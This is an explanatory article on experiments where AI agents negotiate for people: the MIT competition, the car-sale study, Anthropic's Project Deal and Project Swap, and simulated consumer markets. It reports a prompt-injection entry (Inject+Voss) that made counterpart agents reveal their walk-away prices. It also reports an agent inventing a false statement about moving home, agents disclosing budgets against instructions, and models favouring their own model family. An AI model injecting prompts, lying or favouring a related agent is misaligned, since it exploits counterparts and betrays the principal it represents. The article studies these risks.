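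Warm agents earned more because they reached more deals. The estimates for joint value imply that agents 50 points warmer reached about 10 more deals per 100 negotiations in the employment scenario and 12 more in the rental one. Once a deal was certain, warmth usually reduced the agent's share. Warmth had no clear effect on the joint value of signed contracts.

In all four scenarios, an agent's warmth benefited the other side more than it benefited the agent's own principal. The other side shared the benefit of the extra deals and also got slightly better terms. A principal who cares only about their own result will therefore tend to choose less warmth than would be best for the market.

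Dominance mostly moved money from one side to the other. In the chair sale, counting failed talks, a dominance score 50 points higher brought the agent's principal about $3 more and cost the counterparty about $2.50. Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate in any of the final's three scenarios, which suggests that the ruthless agent's trouble came more from its lack of warmth than from its dominance. Therapist 2.0 was nearly as dominant as the ruthless agent, and MIT Sloan reports that it was good at both reaching deals and claiming value.

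These effects are averages over many negotiations. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in an agent's earnings from one negotiation to the next, so a person selling one chair would not notice the difference, though a firm with thousands of suppliers could.

The estimates also don't prove that warmth caused the better results. Entrants chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have written more careful instructions in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner method, in which researchers set each agent's position on the two scales and keep it fixed over many negotiations. Warmth might also matter less in other markets. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if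 the other side treats it coldly.

Among the 157 people who submitted prompts in both rounds, average warmth fell and average dominance rose after they had seen how they compared with others. Walsh reports that many entrants expected a hard-nosed agent to do best. The final also brought new scenarios, so competition may not be the only reason for the shift. Still, if the estimates are right, many principals independently made the same counterproductive change. This resembles a correlated error, but it came from a belief the principals shared rather than from the model.

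### If everyone copied the winner

Two of the leading entries relied on tactics that have no close equivalent among people. NegoMate, the overall winner, had the model prepare for bargaining by writing a long analysis of its aims, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It earned the most points in the two contract scenarios and left the second-best impression on its counterparts. Prompt injection, which is text designed to make another model treat it as an instruction, put Inject+Voss second in value claimed. The text got counterparts to disclose the terms they would eventually accept. In one chair sale, the buyer's agent disclosed a final offer of $120 and the seller's agent took it, which gave the seller the entire surplus.

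Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall position. A principal who never expects to meet the same counterparty again might not mind leaving a bad impression. The tactic is also especially dangerous in a homogeneous population, because someone who finds a message that works on one agent can try it on all the others that use the same model. Every agent in the competition used GPT-4o-mini, so we can't tell from the results how much a mixture of models would have limited the damage, and newer models may react differently.

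A winning prompt is easy to copy because it is only text. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test a market in which everyone uses the same prompt, where every negotiation would be between copies of the same agent. No agent in their study met a copy of itself, and the same was true in the 2011 ANAC tournament. HardHeaded, which won that tournament, did badly when it negotiated against a copy of itself.

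If every agent in the chair sale were a copy of the best one, they could not match its $49 average, because each pair would have only $80 to divide, or $40 each on average. At least $9 of the best agent's average therefore came at other agents' expense. In the contract negotiations, the winner, NegoMate, averaged 2,171 points across the two contracts, but a pair of agents that always reached a typical deal would average about 2,440 points each. If copies of NegoMate closed nearly every negotiation, they could all do better than the original did.

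They might not close them, though. NegoMate's instructions are to ask the other side for a price and not to name one first. This works if the other agent names a price, but two copies of NegoMate would each wait for the other. The model might ignore the rule to keep the conversation moving, or it might waste many messages, and only a trial would show which.

The effects of copying a general style could depend heavily on the style. If every agent in the rental scenario became 50 points warmer, the estimates imply that each side would gain about 550 points, 228 from its own agent's warmth and 325 from the other agent's. If every agent in the chair sale became 50 points more dominant, each side would gain about $3 from its own agent's dominance and lose about $2.50 from the other agent's. Both calculations assume that effects measured among very different agents would stay the same once the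 agents were alike. That assumption can fail, as in the Hawk–Dove example, where insistence is an advantage only while it is rare.

### Agents compared with people

Unlike the MIT competition, *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, included a comparison group of people who negotiated the same deals with each other. Participants bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so every sale created a surplus of $4,000.

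Each participant wrote two prompts, one for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. The researchers asked for a playbook that would work in a range of situations and gave examples of good and bad ones. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds, and each person received a bonus of a thousandth of the average surplus their two agents won. Someone whose agents always got half the surplus would have earned $2.

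Everyone thus had the same goal and the same alternatives, so differences in outcomes couldn't come from some people wanting a car more than others or being more afraid of losing a sale. They had to come from how people pursued the goal, the model's randomness, or the agents they happened to meet.

In the comparison group, people bargained with each other in real time over the same car, each as either buyer or seller. They followed the same format as the agents. One side proposed a price, the other accepted or rejected it, and the talks ended when the two sides agreed or ran out of rounds.

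The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that the agents' outcomes were, "if anything", more dispersed than the people's. They should have been less dispersed if a shared model made everyone bargain alike. The agents' outcomes had one peak at zero and another at an even split. Among people, an even split was the most common result, according to Bronevetsky (2026), whose *Agentic Interactions* summarizes a talk that Imas gave about the study.

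The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because people who bargain face to face or in real time often share an idea of fairness, which makes their deals similar even without software. The agents varied at least as much as a group whose members were fairly alike. This contradicts the prediction that delegation must make outcomes more uniform, but it does not establish that the agents used a wide range of strategies.

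Imas and colleagues also had to rule out the model's own randomness. They paired each person's agents with many counterparts and checked whether the results followed the author. Much of the variation did:

- Participants' measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes.
- The text of the prompts explained 63%. The researchers measured this by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content.
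- Bronevetsky's summary of the talk puts the share that could be predicted from the individual author at 73%.

These shares overlap and should not be added together, because an author's character can affect the outcome only through what the author writes. A long numerical description of a text can pick up accidental patterns, so the 63% is best taken as a rough indication that wording matters a great deal.

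The large effect of prompts in the car sale is consistent with how little warmth and dominance explained in the MIT competition. Those two broad scores leave out almost everything a prompt contains, such as its opening offer, its schedule of concessions and its rule for walking away. The car sale also had only one issue and one set of limits, so a prompt could determine the price more directly.

### Which differences carry over

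The agents were not told who had written their prompts, yet the writers' gender and personality helped to predict the results. According to Bronevetsky, the best predictors were demographic characteristics, negotiating experience and behaviour in economic games. There was a gender gap both when people bargained themselves and when their agents did, but in opposite directions. Delegation can therefore reverse existing inequalities, so a group that does worse when its members bargain in person may do better when they write instructions, and vice versa.

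*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and finds that it varies considerably and depends on the kind of person giving the instructions. All participants in the experiment wanted the largest possible surplus, so a person whose agents earned little had usually instructed them poorly. The total available was fixed at $4,000 per sale, so whatever fluent participants gained beyond their half came from less fluent ones.

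Imas and colleagues report that using a better model had little effect on the results and did not remove these differences. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* that stronger agents extract more from weaker ones. Both findings can be true if everyone upgrades, since the two sides' advantages then offset each other. A principal who upgrades alone could still gain.

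The differences may also shrink over time. Bronevetsky's summary suggests that models trained specifically to negotiate would depend less on how a principal phrases the instructions and more on what the principal wants. People who write poor instructions would then lose less. Outcomes would still vary if principals wanted different things, which the experiment was designed to prevent.

Copying would reduce the variety sooner. The participants in the car sale and the MIT entrants each wrote their own prompts. In a commercial market, many people would probably use a template from the app or a popular prompt they found online. That would help the least fluent people most and remove much of the variation that both studies measured.

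### Varied outcomes and a shared lean

Even wide variation between principals is compatible with a bias that all their agents share. Suppose the price that a seller's agent obtains has three parts:

price = fair price + *b* + *d*

Here *b* is the model's bias, which is the same for every seller, and *d* is the effect of one seller's own instructions, which averages zero across sellers. The spread of prices depends only on *d*, so researchers can't use it to tell whether *b* is zero or very large.

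Suppose the fair price in the car sale is $20,000, the model makes every seller's agent concede $300 too much, and instructions move individual prices up or down by about $600. Some sellers will get $20,500 and others $19,000. Over 1,000 sales, the differences due to instructions largely cancel out, but the $300 concessions add up, and sellers as a group lose around $300,000 to buyers. No individual seller could detect this from their own sale, because the $300 is only half the size of the ordinary variation.

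Both studies are poorly suited to detecting whether a model favours one role over the other. Each MIT agent played both roles, and Vaccaro and colleagues averaged its results. Imas and colleagues likewise paid each participant for the average of a buyer's and a seller's result. If the model favoured buyers, every participant would gain as a buyer and lose as a seller, so the average would not change.

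The MIT data hint that something like this may have happened. In completed chair sales, the gains of the two sides had a standard deviation of $29, whereas prices spread evenly between $40 and $120 would have produced only $23. Most prices may have been near one end of that range. If every chair had sold for $109, sellers would have gained $69 and buyers $11, giving a standard deviation of $29. But prices bunched at both ends could produce the same figure without favouring either role, so we would need the average price to draw a conclusion.

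In other experiments, language models shared tendencies that people did not show. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models fixed on extreme points of the range of possible agreements, regardless of which side had more leverage, while people adapted to the situation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had 216 people and several kinds of AI agents play the same bargaining game. The language models obtained about as much total surplus as the people, but tended to make cautious offers that conceded more.

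The models leaned towards extreme positions in one case and easy concessions in the other. The direction of the lean therefore seems to depend on the game, and a principal cannot correct for it by always telling the agent to be tougher. Similar totals can also be misleading. In the second experiment, people and models reached about the same surplus but bargained differently, so their results could differ against an opponent who had learned to exploit one of the two approaches.

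If the model makes buyers and sellers equally soft or equally stubborn, the average price stays fair and only the number of deals changes. When all the agents use the same model, the deal rate can therefore show the model's influence better than the price does. The 68% deal rate in the chair sale might partly reflect such a shared tendency, although the organisers' scoring and the entrants' own preference for hard bargaining could also have produced it.

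To measure the lean, researchers would have to run the same prompts on several models and record average prices separately for buyers and sellers. Changing the model made little difference to the car sales, which counts against a large lean peculiar to one model. But the models tested could still share a lean, since companies train them on similar text and by similar methods.

Participants in both studies also had good reason to write careful instructions, since the MIT entrants competed for prizes and the car buyers and sellers for bonuses. Both groups could practise. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that such studies leave aside how much control users have over an agent during the negotiation, and compares agents that act alone with ones that only advise or coach. Users who can step in might preserve more of their own style than they could with a prompt written in advance. They might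 preserve less if they give an agent only a few casual wishes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a chatbot interviewed participants and their answers became their agents' instructions, but the bargaining style they asked for had little effect.

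## Anthropic's two marketplaces of Claude agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets in which agents traded its employees' belongings. In the MIT competition and the car sale, the researchers invented the goods, set the reservation prices and paired up the agents. In Anthropic's markets, the agents had to find their own trading partners and could choose among several, and only the participants knew what the goods were worth to them.

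### Project Deal

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees of Anthropic's San Francisco office, each for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they hoped to buy and at what price, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

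The agents traded in a Slack channel. They acted in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's, or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language and couldn't consult their principals once trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that people handed over the goods their agents had sold in it. They didn't learn which run was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

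This design changes only the mix of models, as a test of homogeneity should. But swapping Haiku for Opus makes the agents more capable as well as more alike, and separating the two effects would have required a third, Haiku-only market. Even the mixed runs contained only Claude models, so they can't show how Claude bargains with another company's agents.

In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The average participant took part in 5.4 deals, counting purchases and sales, and spent about $58.

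One of the goods was a broken folding bicycle. The buyer, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it opened by saying it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle of any kind. The seller's agent asked for $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they agreed on the midpoint, $65. Everyone had a budget of $100, so stating the limit revealed little, but an agent that volunteers its limit before hearing a price is easy to exploit. A seller's agent as tough as HardHeaded would have asked for close to $100.

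### What the stronger model gained

Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the runs and estimated that Opus agents sold it for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean sale price of $20.05.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with Haiku on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
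| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

A side that upgrades to Opus gets a better price at its counterparty's expense. If both sides upgrade, that advantage disappears and the price barely changes.

The total transfer from Haiku users to Opus users in a mixed market was modest. The four runs produced 782 deals, or about 195 each. If half the deals in a mixed run paired Opus with Haiku, and the price in each shifted by about $2.50, then the transfer was roughly $250, or about $7 for each Haiku user.

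Anthropic also reports average prices without adjusting for the items sold. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so much of it probably reflects differences in the goods these pairs traded.

The adjusted estimates are also imprecise. Their p-values imply a plausible range of about $0.30 to $5 for the seller's advantage and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's. Anthropic adds that the estimates may overstate the effect, because agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus agents may have been better at spotting good ones.

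A higher price can reflect a transfer from buyer to seller, a better match between them, or both. The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, so the total surplus was the same and the $27 difference was purely a transfer. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid against one another, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. If the bidding led Opus to a buyer who valued the ruby more, part of the higher price reflects a better match, which is a gain for the market as a whole.

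In the mixed runs, Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. These deals could be additional, or Haiku agents might otherwise have made them. If they were all additional, replacing the 35 or so Haiku agents with Opus would add about 36 deals to a market, since every deal has two participants. But the real run, which was all-Opus, produced 186 deals, fewer than the average of 199 in the other three runs. For the all-Opus runs to average 36 more deals than the mixed ones, the second all-Opus run would have needed about 241. One run can fall short by chance, but the figures suggest that Opus agents took many of their extra deals from Haiku agents.

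### Why these figures don't measure efficiency

To calculate the possible surplus, Anthropic would have needed to know what each of the more than 500 items was worth to its owner and to each of the 68 other participants, which is at least 34,000 valuations. The interviews recorded sellers' minimum prices and what buyers would pay for the kinds of things they wanted, but buyers hadn't seen the listings. People may also give their agent a stricter limit than their real one to try to get a better deal.

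About a third of the listed items sold in the real run. This share doesn't measure efficiency, because many of the unsold items may have been worth more to their owners than to anyone else.

Some of the completed deals may have been mistakes. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase counts as a successful deal and its price looks normal, but he may have valued a second snowboard at less than he paid. An agent that misunderstands its principal can destroy surplus without this being visible in the trading record.

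### Losses that users did not notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

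Participants were well placed to notice because they saw all four results side by side. In an ordinary market, a person sees only their own agent's deals and has nothing to compare them with.

Still, the survey is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, the result would be statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred the same model. If 61% of all users preferred their Opus results, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The fairness averages could also hide bad deals for Haiku users. If the scale runs from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", a Haiku user's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out and leave an average near 4.

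Participants may also have had good reasons to prefer a Haiku bundle. The price estimates imply that a person's two bundles differed by around $14 in total, and someone might accept losing that much in exchange for items they liked better. Haiku would then have cost them money without leaving them worse off overall.

If users don't notice that their agents are weak, those agents could survive in a market for a long time. The meta-game analysis of the ANAC tournament assumed that principals switch to whichever agent gives them the highest payoff, but they can only do so if they know how the agents perform. A principal satisfied with a weak agent has no reason to switch, nor do counterparties who gain from the agent's weakness have any reason to point it out.

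### Tone and asking price

Some participants in Project Deal wanted a friendly agent, including one who was trading with coworkers and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. A different participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

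Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They received about $6 more for what they sold, but the asking prices they gave in their interviews were also about $26 higher, which accounts for almost all of the difference. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was not a significant difference.

A principal's asking price is also an instruction, so these results don't mean that instructions were irrelevant. Sellers who asked for a higher price got more, though some may have had better goods. This helps to reconcile Project Deal with the car sale studied by Imas and colleagues, where the prompts mattered a great deal but could control much more than the agent's tone.

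The estimates for tone are also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The estimate for buyers is compatible with aggressive instructions saving a little over $3 per purchase, which is more than the estimated benefit of using Opus. Project Deal therefore found clearer evidence for an effect of the model than for an effect of tone.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy. The Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that 201 people took part.

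Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers used the rankings to score how well the agents had represented people. This gave them a record of participants' preferences that didn't depend on the agents' own understanding, which Project Deal lacked. But a ranking doesn't show how much more someone wants one book than another, so it can't be used to calculate surplus in dollars.

Based on the short chat, agents put 61% of the book pairs in the same order as their principals did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat.

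If the 61% also applies when an agent compares the book it thinks best with each of the other nine, its principal would prefer three or four of those nine on average. Even an agent that got the book it wanted would then get its principal's fourth or fifth choice on average, while a book picked at random would average between fifth and sixth. Agents may be better at identifying a favourite than at ordering a typical pair, in which case the results would be better.

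#### Poor information and poor trading

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. This lack of information is easy to confuse with poor trading, because both leave people with books they don't much want.

Suppose Ana has a thriller and Ben has a history book, and each would prefer the other's. If Ana's agent wrongly ranks thrillers as her favorite, it will refuse to swap. Better bargaining skill would not fix this, because refusing is the right choice under that ranking. Judged by the agents' rankings, the market missed no worthwhile trades, even though Ana and Ben would both have gained from the swap.

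Poor trading would mean that agents know what their principals want but fail to get it. This can easily happen when people exchange goods directly. Suppose Ana wants Ben's book, Ben wants Cleo's and Cleo wants Ana's. No swap between two of them would give both the book they want, so an agent that looks only for direct swaps will find none, although a three-way exchange would give everyone their first choice.

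If a computer had everyone's true rankings, it could find such exchanges with a standard procedure called top trading cycles:

1. Each person points to the owner of the book they like best among those still available, which may be their own.
2. Following the pointers from person to person must eventually lead back to someone already visited, which reveals at least one closed loop.
3. Everyone in a loop receives the book they pointed to and leaves with it.
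4. The remaining people repeat the process until nobody is left.

When everyone starts with one book and ranks the books without ties, nobody ends up with a book they like less than their own, and no further trade could help anyone without hurting someone else. Nobody can gain by misstating their ranking either, unlike the buyers and sellers in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

The main obstacle in Project Swap was therefore probably the short interview, not secrecy. Participants had every reason to tell their agents what they liked, but five minutes was too short for the agents to find out. A longer interview could improve the result for many people at once, whereas in Project Deal much of what a better bargainer gained came from someone else. But an agent that knows more about its principal can also reveal more if a counterpart tricks it.

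#### Re-running the trading floors

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also supposed to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by six times as much, about 0.12. If the scale runs evenly from a person's tenth choice to their first, the upgrade was worth about one place in the ranking and ruthlessness about a fifth of a place.

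This result supports Project Deal's finding and comes from a better test, because the researchers assigned the instructions instead of comparing people who had chosen different ones. It is also consistent with the MIT competition's finding that telling an agent to be ruthless brings its principal little.

凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that every participant would get one. This makes the 0.02 hard to interpret for a whole market, because it comes from comparing ruthless and cooperative agents that traded alongside each other, and the ruthless ones may have relied on the others' concessions. If all the agents were ruthless, none would make those concessions and some people might not get a book. The total loss could then be much larger than 0.02 per person, as in the Hawk–Dove example.

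The benefit of upgrading to Opus is ambiguous for a similar reason. A stronger model might be better at working out which books its principal would like, which need not hurt anyone. It might also be better at getting the popular books, which leaves fewer for others. Only the first benefit would remain if everyone upgraded.

#### How far the results carry over

Participants in both experiments worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They were trading with colleagues for low stakes, with half the items in Project Deal selling for $12 or less. They had little reason to drive a hard bargain, and none to attack a coworker's agent with prompt injections like those in the MIT competition. Anthropic notes that it did not make Project Deal especially competitive, and that companies might design their offers to capture agents' attention or try to get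 agents to reveal information. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well agents serve cooperative people than of how they would cope with determined opponents.

Both markets also used only Claude models, though gaps between weaker and stronger models from other developers have appeared in simulated markets too. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 date from 2025, so the gap between them in Project Deal can't be used to estimate the gap between current models.

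### One company's model on both sides

In both experiments, Anthropic's models represented both parties to every deal. In Project Deal, a participant named Mikaela had allowed her agent to buy itself a gift for less than $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and said they were for Claude. The seller's agent welcomed the idea that they were going to "a fellow Claude", and the sale went through.

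The exchange involved only a few dollars, but it raises the possibility that an agent is more generous to a counterpart from its own model family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models showed consideration for other models' welfare in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when the other model expressed more distress, which would give a counterparty a reason to have its agent express distress.

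The study doesn't show that models go as far as giving up a client's money out of such consideration. Opus 4.8 was less considerate when helping meant giving up more, which might limit the problem. Researchers could test for the problem directly by having an agent bargain twice with the same counterpart, described once as a copy of the agent's own model and once as a rival company's model.

#### The provider's incentives

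A shared provider has mixed incentives even if its agents are impartial. Suppose it could train its agents to be firmer, which would gain each client $3 more per negotiation. The other side would lose $4, more than the client gains, because a few more talks would fail. If a share *s* of counterparties use the same provider, its average client gains $3 from their own agent's firmness and loses 4*s* dollars to the firmness of other clients' agents. The change benefits its clients as a group only if *s* is below 75%.

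A small provider would therefore make its agents firmer, since most of the harm would fall on other companies' clients. A provider that served nearly everyone would harm its own clients by doing this, so it would do better to avoid failed talks. In this respect, a homogeneous population could be more efficient than one split among rival companies.

The provider could still profit by selling stronger agents to both sides. In Project Deal, a user could gain around $2.50 per deal by upgrading from Haiku to Opus while others kept Haiku. If the upgrade cost $1 per deal, each user would have a reason to buy it. But if everyone did, prices would be almost the same as before and everyone would be paying $1 more per deal. The upgrade would be worthwhile for users as a group only if Opus also found better matches or saved deals that would otherwise fail.

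#### What agency law requires

In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of legal principles that courts often consult, says that a person acting as an agent for someone else (the principal) must not also act for the opposing party in a transaction without the principal's consent. An agent who acts for both sides must tell each of them so, disclose other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement, and deal fairly with both. If the agent conceals the double role, a principal who didn't know about it can usually cancel the contract.

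These rules do not apply neatly to AI agents. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent, so the duties would have to fall on a person or company. It is unsettled whether a company that supplies the model to both sides is acting for either of them. The answer may depend on whether the company offers a general-purpose model or a negotiating service. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for such agents don't exist yet.

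Two copies of a model are in some ways like two lawyers at the same firm. American professional rules generally extend one lawyer's conflict of interest to the firm's other lawyers, partly because colleagues can share confidential information and have a common financial interest. A provider can address the confidentiality concern by keeping the two clients' conversations separate, so the buyer's agent never sees the seller's minimum price. Separation doesn't address the concern about common interest, because the same company still decides how firmly both agents bargain.

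The agents' conduct could also create legal problems. In Project Deal, one agent made up a recent move to a new home while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog. This did no harm, but a false statement about a used car or an applicant's experience could invalidate a contract.

#### Loyalty and fairness

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's summary, the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The work covers haggling over purchases, disputes with customer service and negotiations for higher pay. Anthropic declined to comment.

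Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that confirms what the agent is to do and which rules it must follow. The document could also help with consent if it disclosed that the other side might be using the same company's model. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 describes a broader effort to work out "negotiation norms" for dealings between models.

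Checking in more often would have prevented the duplicate snowboard purchase, but it also makes delegating less convenient. Similarly, an agent that distrusts every claim is harder to trick but may turn down honest offers.

The hardest part is deciding how much an agent may give up for fairness. A client might agree to a fair-dealing rule that applies to everyone, because it protects them whenever they face a stronger counterparty. This works best for people who both buy and sell, as in Project Deal, because their gains and losses can balance out over time. It works less well for salary negotiations, where an employee is nearly always on the same side. If the shared model's estimate of a reasonable salary is slightly too low, the employer benefits at the employee's expense every time.

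The limit on efficiency that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved would still apply if one company ran the agents on both sides, unless the company learned, without asking, the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept, for instance from their emails. It could then arrange every worthwhile sale, but it could also decide who gets the surplus.

Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human intermediaries in their report on Project Swap, according to Colliander. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Comparing book rankings is a simple example of such a test.

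Certification could also tell users how well an agent bargains, which they may be unable to judge from their own deals, but they might still be unable to afford a good one. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that capable models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to pay for a representative. But she warned that the gap in bargaining power could widen if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

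## Simulated consumer markets: overspending, first offers and manipulation

In simulated markets, researchers set the buyers' and sellers' price limits themselves, so they can count the deals an agent should have refused. They can also add dishonest sellers without harming anyone. In Anthropic's two markets, by contrast, nobody knew exactly what the goods were worth to each participant, and the participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

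### Agents with budgets and costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes) with their actual retail prices, and had a language model estimate each product's wholesale cost. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the buyer's agent its principal's budget and only the seller's agent the wholesale cost. They told each agent to get the best price it could and to refuse any deal that broke its own limit. Nine models played both buyer and seller against one another and against themselves, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

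Each negotiation was repeated with five buyer budgets. For example, a Toyota Camry in the collection retails at $26,995 and has an estimated cost of $21,596. The buyer could spend up to 20% more than the retail price ($32,394), the retail price itself, the midpoint between retail and cost ($24,296), the cost, or 20% less than the cost ($17,277). With the lowest budget, any sale would exceed the buyer's budget, fall below the seller's cost, or both, so the agents should walk away.

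| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost | Ever paid more than retail with a large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% | No |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% | No |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% | Yes |

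Buyers overspent only with the three budgets that were below the retail price. The overspending rates for those budgets were therefore five thirds of the rates in the table, or about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and 3.6% for GPT-4.1.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900. If the phone was worth $500 to the buyer and had cost the seller $700, the seller gained $200 and the buyer lost $400, for a combined loss of $200.

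Agents also overpaid while staying within their budgets. Some paid more than the retail price, often because the seller asked for their budget early on and they disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to that budget. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between budget levels, but the budget limits themselves may explain part of this gap, since a buyer who can afford only 90% of the retail price needs a discount of at least 10% to buy at all.

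Other negotiations ran to the 30-round limit with neither a deal nor a refusal. This happened mostly to weaker buyer agents with low budgets, which kept asking for a better price after the seller had stated its minimum. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock, but when the budget was below the seller's cost, no worthwhile deal was possible, so the extra rounds wasted only computing time.

### What a weak agent costs

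To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models. When DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, the average discount was 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, and the buyer paid about 2% more in total. With GPT-3.5 as the seller instead, the discount rose to 17.4%, and the seller received 14% less.

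The second figure is the fall in the average payment, from $1.42 million to $1.22 million, although Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI both describe it as lost profit. Profit must have fallen by a much larger percentage. If the wholesale cost is 80% of the retail price, as it is for the Camry, a discount of 6.1% leaves the seller a profit of $13.90 for every $100 of retail price. A discount of 17.4% leaves $2.60, about four fifths less. The buyer gains what the seller loses, so the loss doesn't affect efficiency.

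The seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points from the best buyer to the worst, while against a GPT-3.5 buyer it varied by 14.9 points across sellers. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the opposite, with all the models getting similar prices as sellers and differing more as buyers. One possible reason is that the seller made the first offer in that experiment, whereas the buyer did in Zhu's study.

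### A market where customers search first

Each buyer in Zhu's study dealt with only one seller. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, where agents also have to find one another. A customer's agent searches a directory, sends messages to businesses, receives their proposals and pays for one. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other.

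A typical customer wants a plate of crispy flautas, which cost about $11, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. In the simulation, a satisfied request is worth twice the average price, or $22 here. If the agent pays $10 at a restaurant that meets every requirement, the customer gains $12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without live music, the customer loses $9, because a partly satisfied request is worth nothing.

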